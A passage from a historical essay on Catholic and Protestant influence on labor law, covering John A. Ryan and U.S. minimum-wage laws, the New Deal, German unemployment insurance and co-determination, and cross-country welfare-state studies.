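Hammond's *Strange Bedfellows* summarizes the argument of Ryan's book. Every person has a duty to know and love God, and nobody can fulfil it without some material goods. Each person therefore has a right to those goods, and other people have a duty not to stand in the way. Where people live by wages, that duty falls first on the employer, who distributes the income from what the workers make. If he can pay a living wage and won't, the state must compel him. If he cannot pay, the duty passes to others who are better off. In a line quoted by Commonweal, Ryan wrote that making a man work for less than a living wage is "as truly an act of injustice ...".

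Leo had mentioned the worker's family only in passing, but Ryan made its needs the standard for wages. He wanted single men to receive the family wage too, because employers would otherwise prefer to hire them. He also set an amount, which Leo had not done. *The labor issue in the USA* (Graban, 2017) reports that Ryan calculated a family's needs in 1910 at about $700 a year in a small or medium-sized city and $800 to $900 in a large one. He thought only about a quarter of workers' families in Massachusetts would reach that level even with year-round work.

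In 1909 Ryan published a list of the laws he wanted, including a minimum wage, an eight-hour day, unemployment insurance, provision for sickness and old age, and an income tax. *Who Was John A. Ryan* notes that others had proposed many of these long before and that several were already on their way to becoming law.

### The first state laws

Ryan wrote model minimum wage bills for Minnesota and Wisconsin and testified for them as an expert witness. Both states passed laws in 1913. The Minnesota Legislature (1913) set up a commission and advisory boards with members representing employers and workers, and told the boards to estimate what pay would be "sufficient for living wages for women and minors of ordinary ability". The act defined a living wage by the worker's health and "necessary comforts", as the court noted in *Williams v. Evans*. This definition seems close to Leo's standard.

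Hammond says that Ryan helped draft the Minnesota law. Stieber (2018), in *Minimum Wage Laws*, says that the state passed it at the urging of the Minnesota Woman Suffrage Association. Both can be right, since Ryan could have helped write the bill while the association campaigned for it. But the law covered only women and minors, which left out Ryan's main concern, a living wage for fathers of families. The commission's first order set $8.25 to $8.50 a week for the lowest-paid jobs, or at most $442 for a full year's work.

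Massachusetts had passed the first American minimum wage law in 1912, before any of Ryan's bills succeeded. The Lawrence textile strike that winter gave the law political momentum, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. Its drafters drew largely on New Zealand and Australian laws, according to EBSCO's *Massachusetts Adopts the First Minimum Wage Law in the United States*, and the state's textile manufacturers fought it.

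Eight more states followed in 1913. In *The Rise of American Minimum Wages, 1912-1968*, Fishback and Seltzer (2020) count 15 states and the District of Columbia by 1923. Prasch (2010), in *Monsignor John Ryan on the ethics and economics of minimum wage legislation*, counts 16 states and adds Puerto Rico. He describes the laws as modeled on those of Australia, New Zealand and England. Most states borrowed from abroad the use of a commission that issues separate wage orders for each industry. They did not adopt the family wage for men that an Australian judge had set in the 1907 Harvester ruling, although it was much closer to what Ryan wanted.

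It is hard to credit Catholic voters with the first wave of minimum wage laws, because few of the most heavily Catholic states acted early. Massachusetts was an exception. Fishback and Seltzer's list shows Utah, Nebraska and Washington acting in 1913, while Connecticut, New Jersey and New York waited until 1933, Rhode Island until 1936 and Louisiana until 1938. Catholics made up a much larger share of the population in those five later states than in Utah, Nebraska or Washington. The comparison is rough, because manufacturers also had more power in the industrial East.

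### Edwin O'Hara in Oregon

The case for religious influence is stronger in Oregon, where Catholics were a small minority. Edwin O'Hara, a Portland priest and former student of Ryan's, had founded the city's Catholic Women's League in 1909. In 1912 the Oregon branch of the National Consumers' League, a secular group that campaigned for better working conditions, asked him to chair a committee on the minimum wage, according to Bunting's *Fr. Edwin O'Hara (1881-1956)*. It also asked Caroline Gleason, field secretary of the Catholic Women's League, to organize a survey of women's working conditions in factories, shops and offices. Her findings became the evidence for the minimum-wage bill, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia.

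The legislature passed the bill in 1913. Bunting calls it the first effective minimum wage law for women in the country. The governor put O'Hara at the head of the Industrial Welfare Commission, which had three unpaid members and one paid employee, Gleason, who later became a nun. O'Hara and Gleason, both Catholics, had gathered the facts and helped get the law passed, and then ran the body that enforced it.

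Oregon would probably still have passed a minimum wage law without O'Hara. The Consumers' League had started the campaign and recruited him, and seven other states passed minimum wage laws the same year, including neighboring Washington and California. The bill also passed easily. The Oregon Encyclopedia records three votes against it, while the Oregon Industrial Welfare Commission later told the Supreme Court that there had been none. O'Hara and Gleason probably had more effect on the quality of the evidence and the early enforcement than on whether the state acted.

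Their work also had some effect outside Oregon. Congress's 1918 wage provisions for the District of Columbia were almost identical to Oregon's. But Ohio, where Ryan's students and colleagues also campaigned, passed no minimum wage law until 1933.

### Why other reformers wanted a minimum wage

Ryan's allies rarely argued from natural rights. The British socialist Sidney Webb, whom American reformers read closely, called low-paying trades parasitic because the worker's family or the public had to make up what the employer did not pay. He argued that a legal minimum would lead employers to look for better workers and methods instead of competing to pay the least.

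Some people would then find no employer willing to pay them the minimum. Hammond shows that several economists responded to this problem by proposing eugenics, the attempt to control who has children to improve the population. Webb wanted to isolate people he thought unfit for work and reduce the number of such people born. Frank Taussig of Harvard, who doubted that a minimum wage would do much for women, wrote that people whose incapacity he considered hereditary should not be allowed "to breed".

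Ryan rejected the premise, arguing that if people had rights only because they were useful to society, the lives of the less useful would count for less. He thought Webb's conclusion was correct but his reasoning inadequate, because a worker exists for his own sake and not as part of the nation's productive stock. Ryan belonged to the American Eugenics Society for a time in the 1920s, but Hammond warns against inferring that he supported any particular eugenic policy, and points out that Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilization in 1930.

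This disagreement had little effect on the statutes, since a legislator could vote for the same wage board on Webb's grounds or on Ryan's. The sociologist T. J. Riley, reviewing *A Living Wage* in 1907, thought its chapters on natural rights would convince only readers who did not need persuading. Without Ryan, the minimum wage movement would have lacked a skilled drafter and its best link to Catholics, but it would still have had its foreign models, its economists and the women's organizations that did much of the campaigning.

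### From *Adkins* to the Fair Labor Standards Act

Employers challenged the wage laws in court. In *Stettler v. O'Hara* (1917), the Supreme Court split four to four, which left Oregon's law in force. In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), it struck down the District of Columbia's law five to three, holding that the law violated the freedom of employers and workers to make their own contracts.

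Leo XIII had rejected free agreement as the test of a just wage, yet both Catholics on the Court, Joseph McKenna and Pierce Butler, voted with the majority. Butler came from the same Minnesota county as Ryan, and in 1936 he wrote the opinion that struck down New York's minimum wage law as well. He evidently did not think an encyclical should determine how he interpreted the Constitution.

Some states kept their laws and issued advisory wage rates. In 1933, after pay had collapsed in the Depression, seven states passed new laws, many based on a standard bill from the National Consumers' League. The New York case of 1936 concerned a Brooklyn laundry manager who had paid nine women $10 a week. When he was forced to raise their pay to the legal $14.88, he made them hand back the difference. Three dissenting justices wrote that workers' "economic necessities" could force a wage upon them. Leo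 had said much the same, but the three justices, one Protestant and two Jewish, said that the country had learned this from the experience of the previous ten years.

The Court reversed itself in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), upholding Washington's 1913 minimum wage law in a suit by a hotel chambermaid for $216.19 in back pay. Justice Owen Roberts cast the deciding vote. Many historians think he changed sides because President Franklin Roosevelt was threatening to add justices to the Court. Others reply that the justices had voted before Roosevelt announced the plan, but they don't credit the churches either.

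Congress could now try for a national law. Grossman writes in *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* that Labor Secretary Frances Perkins had her department's lawyers prepare a bill, which Roosevelt's advisers Thomas Corcoran and Benjamin Cohen reworked. The Senate passed a version in July 1937, but the House sent the bill back to committee that December. Southern Democrats feared losing their region's advantage in cheap labor. Unions were also divided, and Samuel (2000) argues in *Troubled passage* that this prolonged the fight. Fishback and Seltzer date the turning point to the spring of 1938, after supporters of the bill had won Democratic primaries in Florida and Alabama. William Connery and Mary Norton, who led the effort in the House, were both Catholic, but they also represented industrial districts whose voters stood to gain.

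The Fair Labor Standards Act set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and a standard week of 44 hours. Unlike nearly all the state laws, it covered men. Working those hours all year at the minimum would earn someone $572, less than Ryan's estimate of what a family in a small city had needed in 1910, even before adjusting for inflation. Congress raised the rate many times, but Fishback and Seltzer find that full-time work at the national minimum has never brought a family of four above the official poverty line. Ryan got a legal minimum wage for men, but it was closer to what one or two people needed than to what a family needed.

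### The Bishops' Program and New Deal law

The claim that Ryan shaped the New Deal, Roosevelt's program of economic reform in the 1930s, rests mostly on a document he wrote in December 1918. The National Catholic War Council, which coordinated Catholic support for the war effort, wanted a postwar plan. The priest responsible for it panicked and turned to Ryan, who dictated the plan two days later, according to *The Bishop's Program of Social Reconstruction*. Crisis Magazine's *The Bishops Program of 1919* says it took him five hours. Four bishops approved the plan, and a publicist released it on Lincoln's birthday, 12 February 1919. People soon called it the Bishops' Program, though the council had no authority to speak for the whole American church.

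The table compares the main proposals in the National Catholic War Council's *Social Reconstruction* (1919) with the law at the end of 1938.

| Proposal in 1919 | Federal law by the end of 1938 |
|---|---|
| State minimum wages, enough for a family for men and for one person for women | A national minimum of 25 cents an hour for both sexes in interstate industry |
| Insurance against sickness, disability, unemployment and old age, with no contribution from workers on low pay | Insurance against unemployment and old age only (1935), with a payroll tax on low-paid workers as well as employers |
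| The right to organize and bargain, and a permanent War Labor Board | The right to organize and bargain, with a board to protect it but no power to set wages (1935) |
| A tax to end child labor | A ban on interstate trade in goods made with "oppressive child labor" (1938) |
| A permanent national employment service | A rebuilt employment service (1933) |
| City housing projects for workers | Federal money for local housing authorities (1937) |
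| Firmer control of monopolies, and heavy taxes on large incomes and inheritances | Higher taxes on large incomes and estates (1935), but a suspension of antitrust law for industries that adopted approved codes (1933–35) |
| Equal pay for women doing the same work as men, and as few women in industry as practicable | No general equal pay law until 1963 |
| A share for workers in management and, eventually, ownership of industry | No general law |

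Ryan's program does resemble the New Deal, especially on social insurance, unions and child labor. But he wrote in the program that substantially all of these measures had already been recognized by the government during the war or endorsed by important groups, and he gave this as a reason to expect a sympathetic hearing. The Ohio State Federation of Labor, for example, was asking for a legal minimum wage, old age pensions and insurance against sickness, accidents and unemployment. Ryan kept a file of more than forty such plans from various countries and organizations.

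Worker ownership was the proposal that owed most to Leo XIII, who had wanted property spread more widely. Ryan wrote that the majority of workers must somehow come to own at least part of the tools and plants they worked with. Congress did not act on this in the 1930s, though the American bishops were still quoting the passage a century after Ryan wrote it, in the USCCB's *Labor Day Statement 2019* (2019). The New Deal thus matched the program most closely where secular reformers wanted the same thing, and left out its most distinctively Catholic part.

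The minimum wage is a partial exception. The National Catholic War Council's *Program of Social Reconstruction* (1919) records that the American Federation of Labor, the country's most powerful labor organization, wanted workers to win a living wage through their unions rather than through legislation. Ryan objected that this neglected workers too weak to bargain. He supported minimum wage laws before the national federation did, though not before its branches in California and Ohio, and Congress eventually passed one.

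### Ryan in the Roosevelt years

The program had little effect in the 1920s. Business groups and some bishops attacked it, and Cardinal William O'Connell of Boston thought parts of it "socialistic", according to Catholic University's *Catholics and Social Welfare*. Ryan kept promoting its ideas as head of the Social Action Department of the bishops' national organization from 1920 until he died in 1945.

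Ryan had access to government under Roosevelt. According to *FDR to John A. Ryan; Ryan to FDR*, he sat on the advisory council to the committee that drafted the Social Security Act. *Shall the NRA Be Scrapped?, 1934* describes how Roosevelt made him one of three members of a board that heard complaints about the National Recovery Administration, which ran the industrial codes, in 1934. Many Catholic thinkers admired the codes because they seemed to embody the encyclicals' teaching. Ryan defended the agency that October, but the Supreme Court struck down the codes seven months later.

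These posts gave Ryan a chance to be heard, but there is little evidence that he decided anything. The advisory council had more than twenty members. In September 1935, when Roosevelt asked him and other clergy for their views on Social Security, Ryan didn't address the subject and wrote that the public works program was too small. Ryan, whose friends jokingly called him the Right Reverend New Dealer, was also politically useful to Roosevelt. Charles Coughlin, a priest with a large radio audience, turned against the president and called him a communist. In 1936 the Democrats asked Ryan to answer Coughlin because they feared losing votes, according to *Two Roosevelt Supporters*.

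Clemmer (2025), writing for the Catholic lobby NETWORK, claims in *Msgr. John Ryan* that Catholic social justice "majorly shaped" the New Deal because Roosevelt took a priest's advice. Historians of the period usually begin with other causes. *Labor Democratizes America, 1935-1939*, from Who Built America?, traces the laws of 1935 to the strikes of summer 1934 and the Democratic gains in that fall's elections, and credits a network of women reformers with pressing for social protection. Graban, who is sympathetic to Ryan, concludes that Ryan's direct influence on American labor relations is difficult to determine.

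Ryan's biographer Broderick reports in *Ryan, John Augustine* that Ryan saw the Fair Labor Standards Act as the culmination of his life's work. But Broderick also says Ryan took his economic analysis mainly from the English writer John A. Hobson, who blamed depressions on too little consumer spending. Broderick judges that Ryan did more than anyone else to bring Catholics "abreast of American progressive thought". If Broderick is right, much of the influence ran from secular reform into the church. That could still have helped the New Deal, because Roosevelt depended on Catholic voters and Ryan could assure them that Roosevelt's laws were compatible with their faith. The laws would probably have passed in much the same form without Ryan, but perhaps with less Catholic support.

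### The child labor amendment

Catholic leaders worked against each other on child labor. The Supreme Court struck down a federal child labor law by a single vote in 1918, and in 1922 it struck down the tax that the Bishops' Program had recommended. Reformers then sought a constitutional amendment. In 1924 Congress approved one that would have let it regulate the work of anyone under 18, and sent it to the states.

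Ryan supported the amendment, but Cardinal O'Connell fought it. O'Connell, the son of an immigrant factory worker, feared it would transfer control of children from their parents to a "centralized bureaucracy". He could appeal to the same tradition as Ryan, since Leo XIII had defended the family against the state as well as the worker against the employer. Massachusetts voters rejected the amendment by about three to one in a November 1924 referendum.

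Manufacturers and farm groups also campaigned against the amendment across the country, so O'Connell was not the only cause of that defeat. But in a state with so many Catholic voters, an archbishop's opposition probably lost the amendment more support than a professor's approval could win back. By 1937 only 28 of the required 36 states had ratified it. In 1938 Congress instead limited child labor through the Fair Labor Standards Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

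### The Protestant churches and the twelve-hour day

Protestants drew up a labor program a decade before the Catholic bishops did. In December 1908 the Federal Council of Churches, a federation of some thirty denominations, adopted the Social Creed of the Churches, based on a text that the Methodists had approved that May. It called for an end to child labor, limits on women's work, one day of rest in seven, shorter hours and a living wage in every industry. Like Leo XIII, the council specified no amounts. It could not bind its member churches or their members, and unions and reform groups had already made most of these demands.

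A Protestant investigation of the steel industry had a more visible result. Hundreds of thousands of steelworkers went on strike in September 1919. The companies called the strike a revolutionary plot and broke it by January. The Interchurch World Movement, a short-lived alliance of Protestant churches, sent investigators to the steel towns and published their report in July 1920. They found that about half the workers had a twelve-hour day and that the strike grew out of real grievances, not a conspiracy.

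The companies kept the twelve-hour day for another three years. President Warren Harding asked their executives in 1922 to give it up, and an engineers' study that year found that steel plants could run on eight-hour shifts. In May 1923 an industry committee nevertheless said the change was impractical because there were too few workers. The Federal Council, the Catholic bishops' organization and the main association of Reform rabbis jointly condemned the committee's position. Harding pressed the companies again, and that summer they promised to end the twelve-hour day. U.S. Steel began moving its men to eight-hour shifts in August.

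After the strikers had lost, the churches provided evidence that the public could trust, and they protested jointly when President Harding was already pushing the companies. They could not compel the companies and had no law to invoke, and Harding and his commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, may well have succeeded without them. Still, the companies were far from meeting the standard when they accepted it, and keeping their promise cost them money. Outsiders could also check whether they had kept it, because thousands of steelworkers knew how long their shifts were.

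## Western Europe: Catholic parties and unions

Several European countries had both a Catholic party and a Catholic union movement, neither of which John A. Ryan had behind him. Pius XII (1950) said in his June address, *Discours du Pape Pie XII aux participants au Congrès international d'études sociales*, that the old industrial countries had developed their labor law over decades, often under the decisive influence of the Catholic social movement. He also rejected a right for employees to share in the economic management of companies, which German Catholics had demanded nine months earlier. Catholic organizations in Europe were strong enough to win laws, but they sometimes disagreed with the pope about which laws to seek.

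### How Catholic teaching reached the German parliament

Germany's Catholic Centre Party had a labor program before any papal encyclical on labor existed. In 1877 Count Ferdinand von Galen, one of its deputies, asked the Reichstag, the national parliament, for Sunday rest and limits on factory work by women and children. Franz Hitze, a priest who entered the Reichstag in 1884, became one of the party's specialists on labor bills.

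The 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* gave this program more authority, and Catholic organizations taught it to workers. Catholic politicians and clergy had founded the largest of these, the Volksverein, in 1890, and it had about 800,000 members by 1914. It published pamphlets and ran courses on economics and social law from its headquarters in Mönchengladbach. A miner who took a course could learn that the pope defended workers' right to join associations, and how to claim sickness insurance.

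Many of the people it trained later ran the Christian trade unions, and some union officials became Centre deputies. Adam Stegerwald, for example, joined the party in 1896 and became general secretary of the Christian union federation in 1903, according to Weimarer Republik's *Adam Stegerwald*. He was national labor minister from 1930 to 1932. A principle could thus pass from a papal letter to a training course, then to a union's demands and a party's program, and finally to a ministry that drafted bills.

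Rome had reservations about these unions because they admitted Protestants as well as Catholics. Some German bishops wanted purely Catholic workers' associations under the guidance of priests. In 1912 Pius X said he preferred such associations and would only tolerate the mixed unions. The mixed unions grew anyway, to about 1.1 million members in 1920. But the socialist unions then had about 8 million, so Catholic teaching reached only a minority of organized workers through the mixed unions.

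### Heinrich Brauns and unemployment insurance

Heinrich Brauns, a priest who had worked for the Volksverein since 1900, became labor minister in 1920. He held the post until 1928 and served in 13 cabinets, according to Wikiwand's *Heinrich Brauns*. Few other ministers of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933, served nearly as long, and Brauns could keep pursuing a bill after a government fell.

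His best-known law created national unemployment insurance in July 1927. Before the First World War, some unions and towns ran their own unemployment funds, but these met only part of the need, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *State unemployment insurance*. The new law gave insured workers a legal right to benefits. Employers and workers each paid half of a contribution of 3% of wages, and their representatives sat with public officials on the bodies that ran the scheme.

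Germany would very probably have insured the unemployed without *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIII wanted workers' associations to keep a fund for members in distress, but he did not ask for a state scheme. Britain, where Catholics were a small minority, had introduced compulsory unemployment insurance for some trades in 1911. The German constitution of 1919 promised support to people who could not find work. Unemployment insurance had also long been one of the unions' main demands, according to *Reichstag Debate on the Unemployment Insurance Act* from German History in Documents and Images. The form of the scheme was not distinctively Catholic either. Employers and workers had paid into and helped run Bismarck's sickness funds since the 1880s.

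The case for Catholic influence is stronger on timing. In 1927 the Social Democrats were in opposition, and the Centre was governing with the German National People's Party, which many landowners and industrialists supported. German History in Documents and Images says that no party that traditionally represented the unions was in the government. That is true of the socialist unions, but the Christian unions had allies in the Centre. A conservative cabinet without the Centre might well have shelved the bill. With Brauns in office, the government introduced it, and the Reichstag passed it by an overwhelming majority.

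The same network could not protect the scheme in the Depression. Heinrich Brüning, a Centre politician and former Christian union official, became chancellor in 1930. His government cut unemployment benefits by decree while Stegerwald was labor minister.

### Worker representation on company boards

After the Second World War, German Catholics took up a demand that came mainly from the socialist labor movement. The unions wanted workers to have as many seats as shareholders on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers of a large German company. *Bedingungsfaktoren für die Einführung der paritätischen Mitbestimmung in der Eisen- und Stahlindustrie*, a history of how this arrangement reached the steel industry, traces the unions' postwar plans to "economic democracy", a program Social Democrats worked out in the 1920s. The unions first called publicly for equal representation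 within companies in August 1946. The British, who occupied the Ruhr, were breaking up its steel groups, and the new companies adopted equal representation on their boards in 1947 and 1948.

Christian trade unionists were a minority in the postwar union movement, which joined them with Social Democrats and Communists in a single organization. They disliked the unions' proposals for public ownership and central planning, which they thought would lead to bureaucracy and collectivism. They found worker representation easier to support. The Christian Democrats, a new party of Catholics and Protestants, had also endorsed a form of it in the British zone's Ahlen program of February 1947.

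Catholics could find some support for the idea in papal teaching. In 1931 Pius XI had advised modifying the wage contract with elements of partnership, so that workers would share in ownership, management or profits, but he had also denied that the ordinary wage contract was unjust in itself. In May 1949 Pius XII told Catholic employers that whoever owns the means of production must "remain master of his economic decisions", within the limits of public law, according to the English text in *An Allocution to Business Men*.

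In September 1949 the Katholikentag, a national assembly of German Catholics, met in Bochum and went much further. Its resolution called a say for all employees in social, personnel and economic matters "a natural right in conformity with God's will", as translated in *The Social Doctrine of the Church and the Economic Management of Enterprises* (Dion, 1951). It also demanded a law. Dion reports that the employers at the meeting had themselves proposed the text. Within days, the union federation's executive welcomed the resolutions as moral support for its work, according to *Die Bochumer Beschlüsse* (Deus, 1950). Deus stressed that the resolutions were not official church teaching, but he thought Catholics could now argue only about how to give workers a say.

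Cardinal Josef Frings, the archbishop of Cologne, soon narrowed the resolution. He explained that "natural right" in the text meant a strong natural fitness that no principle forbade at the present stage of development. He said the right need not extend equally far in all three areas, and managers had to remain free to settle day-to-day business. In economic matters, he suggested that companies could give workers access to company records and more information about production, but he insisted that workers have a say when a company proposed to close a plant.

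Pius XII set a further limit in June 1950. He wrote that neither the labor contract nor the nature of a business necessarily gave employees a right to share in economic management. He was especially worried about outside organizations exercising that right, and he thought unemployment was more urgent. Dion did not read this as a condemnation of the German Catholics. He argued that the pope meant to reserve decisions such as financing, purchasing and sales to owners, while wages, hours and dismissals also concerned workers. Even on this reading, the pope had rejected part of what the German Catholics demanded at Bochum.

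The unions had more immediate leverage. When employers resisted a law that would preserve equal boards, the metalworkers prepared to strike. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, a Catholic and a Christian Democrat, objected in a letter to Hans Böckler, the head of the union federation, that such a strike could only aim to force parliament's decision (*Adenauer's Letter to Böckler*, 1950). Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Eine wegweisende Freundschaft* (2009) reports that the two men met in January 1951, when Cologne made them both honorary citizens, and agreed to look for a solution. Parliament passed the law that spring.

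The law of 21 May 1951, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, covered coal, iron and steel companies that normally employed more than 1,000 people. The standard supervisory board had eleven members: five from the shareholders' side, five from the workers' side and one whom both sides had to accept. The union federations nominated three of the workers' five after consulting the works councils, and these three could come from outside the company. The company also had to appoint a labor director to its management, and could not appoint anyone whom most members on the workers' side voted against.

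Parliament had given outside organizations the kind of role that Pius XII had warned against. He criticized compulsory worker representation again in January 1952, in an address to Italian employers (Pius XII, 1952). Later that year, German workers outside coal and steel won only a third of the seats on supervisory boards. This was closer to what the pope wanted, but employers had also opposed equal representation, so the timing alone doesn't show that he affected the result.

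Social Democrats and unions led the push for worker representation on company boards, many German Catholics followed, and the pope tried to hold those Catholics back. The Bochum resolution may still have made the 1951 compromise easier, because Adenauer could not easily dismiss equal boards as socialism when Catholic employers and workers had jointly endorsed worker representation. But the steel industry already had equal boards before Bochum, and the final law followed a strike threat. Without the resolution, parliament would probably still have kept equal boards in coal and steel, though perhaps with more resistance inside Adenauer's party.

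### Unions in Belgium and the Netherlands, and employers in France

Relative to population, Catholic unions became larger in Belgium than anywhere else. The Christian federation overtook its socialist rival around 1960 and has had roughly 1.5 million members in recent years, in a country of fewer than 12 million people. Belgian unions pay out unemployment benefits, which gives workers a practical reason to join, and many members of the Christian federation did not join out of religious conviction.

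Belgium's Catholic and socialist union federations were both strong, so it is hard to credit either one alone with the country's social law. In 1944, during the German occupation, Catholic and socialist union leaders secretly worked out a plan with employers for compulsory social security. After the liberation, the socialist minister Achille Van Acker put much of it into law.

The Dutch Catholic federation had about 400,000 members in 1960, compared with nearly 500,000 in the socialist federation. The bishops helped maintain the Catholic federation's membership by threatening in 1954 to withhold the sacraments from Catholics who belonged to socialist unions. They withdrew the threat in 1965.

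An earlier Dutch law shows more clearly what a Catholic minister could do. Piet Aalberse, who had led a Catholic social organization, became the country's first labor minister in 1918. The next year he secured an eight-hour day and a 45-hour week, although parliament loosened the limit in 1922. Aalberse had wanted shorter hours for years, but circumstances also helped. The Dutch socialist leader had called for revolution in November 1918, and Germany and France adopted the eight-hour day within months of each other.

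France had no lasting Catholic party before the Second World War, but some Catholic employers acted on their own. Émile Romanet, the Catholic manager of an engineering firm in Grenoble, began paying allowances to workers with children in 1916. Employers then set up funds to share the cost, so that a firm would not lose money by hiring fathers. In 1932 parliament required employers to join such funds. This gave French workers part of the family income that Ryan had wanted wages to provide. Catholics had helped bring it about without a party, but many politicians supported allowances because they wanted more births, and many employers because they preferred them to a general pay rise.

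### The wage clause in Italy's constitution

Article 36 of the Italian constitution, which took effect in January 1948, entitles workers to pay that matches the quantity and quality of their work and is in any case enough to give them and their families a free and dignified existence. The second requirement closely resembles Pius XI's teaching that a wage should support the worker's family.

The Christian Democrats were the largest party in the assembly that wrote the constitution, but they held only 207 of its 556 seats. The Socialists and Communists together held 219, and they also wanted a constitutional right to decent pay. The phrase about quantity and quality closely parallels wording in the Soviet constitution of 1936. Each camp could therefore recognize its own ideas in the article. Without the Christian Democrats, the left would probably still have written a wage clause, but it might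 have been less likely to mention the family.

The clause, which Catholics had helped put into the constitution, did not set an amount for sufficient pay. Parliament passed no general minimum wage in the decades that followed, but in the early 1950s judges began to apply the clause directly. They usually measured sufficient pay by the basic rates that unions and employers had negotiated in collective agreements.

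### Comparisons across countries

Single cases cannot show whether Catholic countries generally treat workers differently, so social scientists have also compared many countries at once. The Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen began the best-known debate with *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990). He measured how far benefits allow people to live without selling their labor, and sorted rich democracies into liberal, conservative and social democratic types. Evelyne Huber, Charles Ragin and John Stephens (1993) examined party strength and social spending, and Kees van Kersbergen studied Christian democracy and the welfare state in *Social Capitalism* (1995). In *On religion and public policy* (1993), the political scientist Francis Castles asked whether Catholicism itself made a difference. The economists Botero, Djankov and colleagues covered many more countries in *The Regulation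 of Labor* (2004) and reached a different conclusion.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esping-Andersen | 18 rich democracies | Pensions, sickness pay and unemployment benefits | A conservative type, including Germany and Austria, that preserves differences of status and owes something to Catholic teaching |
| Van Kersbergen | Mainly Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, with wider comparisons | Social spending and the design of benefits | Christian democratic parties went with high spending and a distinct kind of welfare state |
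| Huber, Ragin and Stephens | 17 rich democracies, 1956–88 | Several measures of social spending | Both Christian and social democratic parties raised spending, Christian democrats mainly through cash benefits |
| Castles | Advanced nations | Welfare spending, family policy and labor market outcomes | A distinct Catholic group of countries, above all on matters that affect women |
| Botero and colleagues | 85 countries, laws as of 1997 | Indexes of employment, union and social security law | Legal tradition explained more than politics did, and religion added little |

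Most of these studies concern benefits and spending. Only Botero and colleagues measured the strictness of labor law directly, using questions such as what it costs to dismiss a worker and whether employers must bargain with unions. A country can spend heavily on pensions and still make dismissal easy. Even measures of the same thing can disagree. Across the 18 countries Esping-Andersen covered, the correlation between his index and Botero and colleagues' social security index was only 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

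Van Kersbergen and Manow (2010) report that scholars who explained welfare states by the strength of socialist workers were surprised to find that Catholic movements had promoted welfare states too. But the finding concerns Christian democratic parties, which also had electoral reasons to spend. A correlation between their strength and high spending cannot show how much encyclicals influenced their leaders.

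The contrast between Catholic and Protestant countries may also be misleading. Manow (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, argues that Calvinists and the free Protestant churches held back welfare states because they distrusted government and preferred self-help. Lutheran churches, which were closer to the state, did not have this effect. In the Netherlands, a Calvinist party that often voted against social legislation sat in nearly every government from 1901 to 1940. In Switzerland, Protestant parties helped defeat social laws in referendums. If Manow is right, some of what looks like the effect of Catholicism is due to Protestant opposition elsewhere. However, Aalberse passed his eight-hour law in a cabinet that included the Dutch Calvinists.

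Manow adds that Spain, Portugal and France built supposedly Catholic welfare states without Christian democratic parties, and that early social legislation in Italy, France and Belgium had anticlerical motives. The Belgian example is doubtful because the Catholic party governed alone there from 1884 to 1914. But in France and Italy, measuring the church's influence by the number of Catholics would mean crediting it with laws that its opponents passed.

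### Legal tradition as a rival explanation

Botero and colleagues explain labor regulation mainly by the origin of a country's legal system. Common law, used in England and its former colonies, gives judges a large role and, on this account, relies more on contracts. Civil law relies more on codes and government supervision. Napoleon spread the French version of civil law through much of Europe, and European empires carried it to Latin America and parts of Africa and Asia. Botero and colleagues reason that when a government regulates a new field, such as work, it will use the methods its lawyers and officials already know.

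In the study's data, legal tradition and national income together accounted for 44% of the variation in employment law and 31% of the variation in union law. Countries with French civil law scored 50 to 100% higher on the indexes for both kinds of law than common law countries did. Countries with long periods of left-wing or centrist government also had stricter labor law, but this link weakened or disappeared in most tests that controlled for legal tradition.

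In the same study, the religious makeup of a country's population in 1900 had no significant effect on its labor laws in 1997. Countries that were more Catholic in 1980 gave unions and benefit claimants somewhat more protection, but the difference was only weakly significant and usually did not hold after controlling for legal tradition.

This result counts against a strong, general effect of Catholic culture. It is weaker evidence about Catholic parties, because the World Bank database that supplied much of the political data generally classes Christian democratic parties as right-wing. Comparing left-wing and centrist governments with right-wing ones therefore groups Adenauer's party with conservatives who opposed labor laws. Controlling for legal tradition may also remove some of the Catholic effect, because Italy, Spain, Portugal, Belgium, France and most of Latin America are both historically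 Catholic and governed by French civil law. Ireland, which is Catholic but has common law, is one of the few rich countries where the two don't coincide, and a result that depends on one or two countries is fragile.

Botero and colleagues illustrate their indexes with Portugal and New Zealand, which had similar incomes. On employment law in 1997, Portugal scored 0.81 and New Zealand 0.16. Both scores reflect recent political changes as well as legal tradition. Portugal adopted its constitution, with its many guarantees for workers, in 1976 after a left-wing revolution. New Zealand had common law throughout, but it pioneered compulsory labor arbitration in 1894 and abolished its old bargaining system in 1991.

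The indexes also measure laws on paper. *Enforcement Matters* finds that countries with stricter labor laws tend to enforce them less, and that the link with legal tradition no longer holds once enforcement is counted. A strict code is therefore weak evidence that a Catholic country protects workers well, as the early years of Belgium's child labor law showed.

### Can researchers isolate the effect of church teaching?

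Researchers have a better chance of isolating the effect of church teaching when it changes suddenly than when they compare countries at one moment, because fixed differences between countries, such as legal traditions, matter less. *Preaching Democracy* (Andersen and Jensen 2017) presents evidence that the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops in 1962–65, had a critical influence on the spread of democracy. If so, church teaching can have large political effects. But the council dealt with the church's own position on political freedom, which bishops could act on without setting wages or creating a labor inspectorate.

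Nobody appears to have published an equally direct test of *Rerum Novarum*'s effect on labor law. Such a test would be harder because unions, socialist parties and the right to vote were all spreading in the 1890s. Researchers could compare how Centre Party deputies and deputies from similar Protestant districts voted on German labor bills before and after 1891. The Centre's 1877 motion suggests that some of any gap between the two groups predated the encyclical.

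## Beyond Catholic parties: courts, rulers and the International Labour Organization

Catholic parties in Germany and the Netherlands could bring votes to a labor bill and keep pressing for it after a setback. In some other countries, church teaching could influence labor law only through a few people: a judge in Australia, a president and an archbishop in Costa Rica, and the rulers of Austria and Portugal. At the International Labour Organization in Geneva, its influence depended on the goodwill of a French socialist. These people could often act faster than a parliament, but the church could not make them follow its own interpretation of the teaching.

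### The Harvester ruling in Australia

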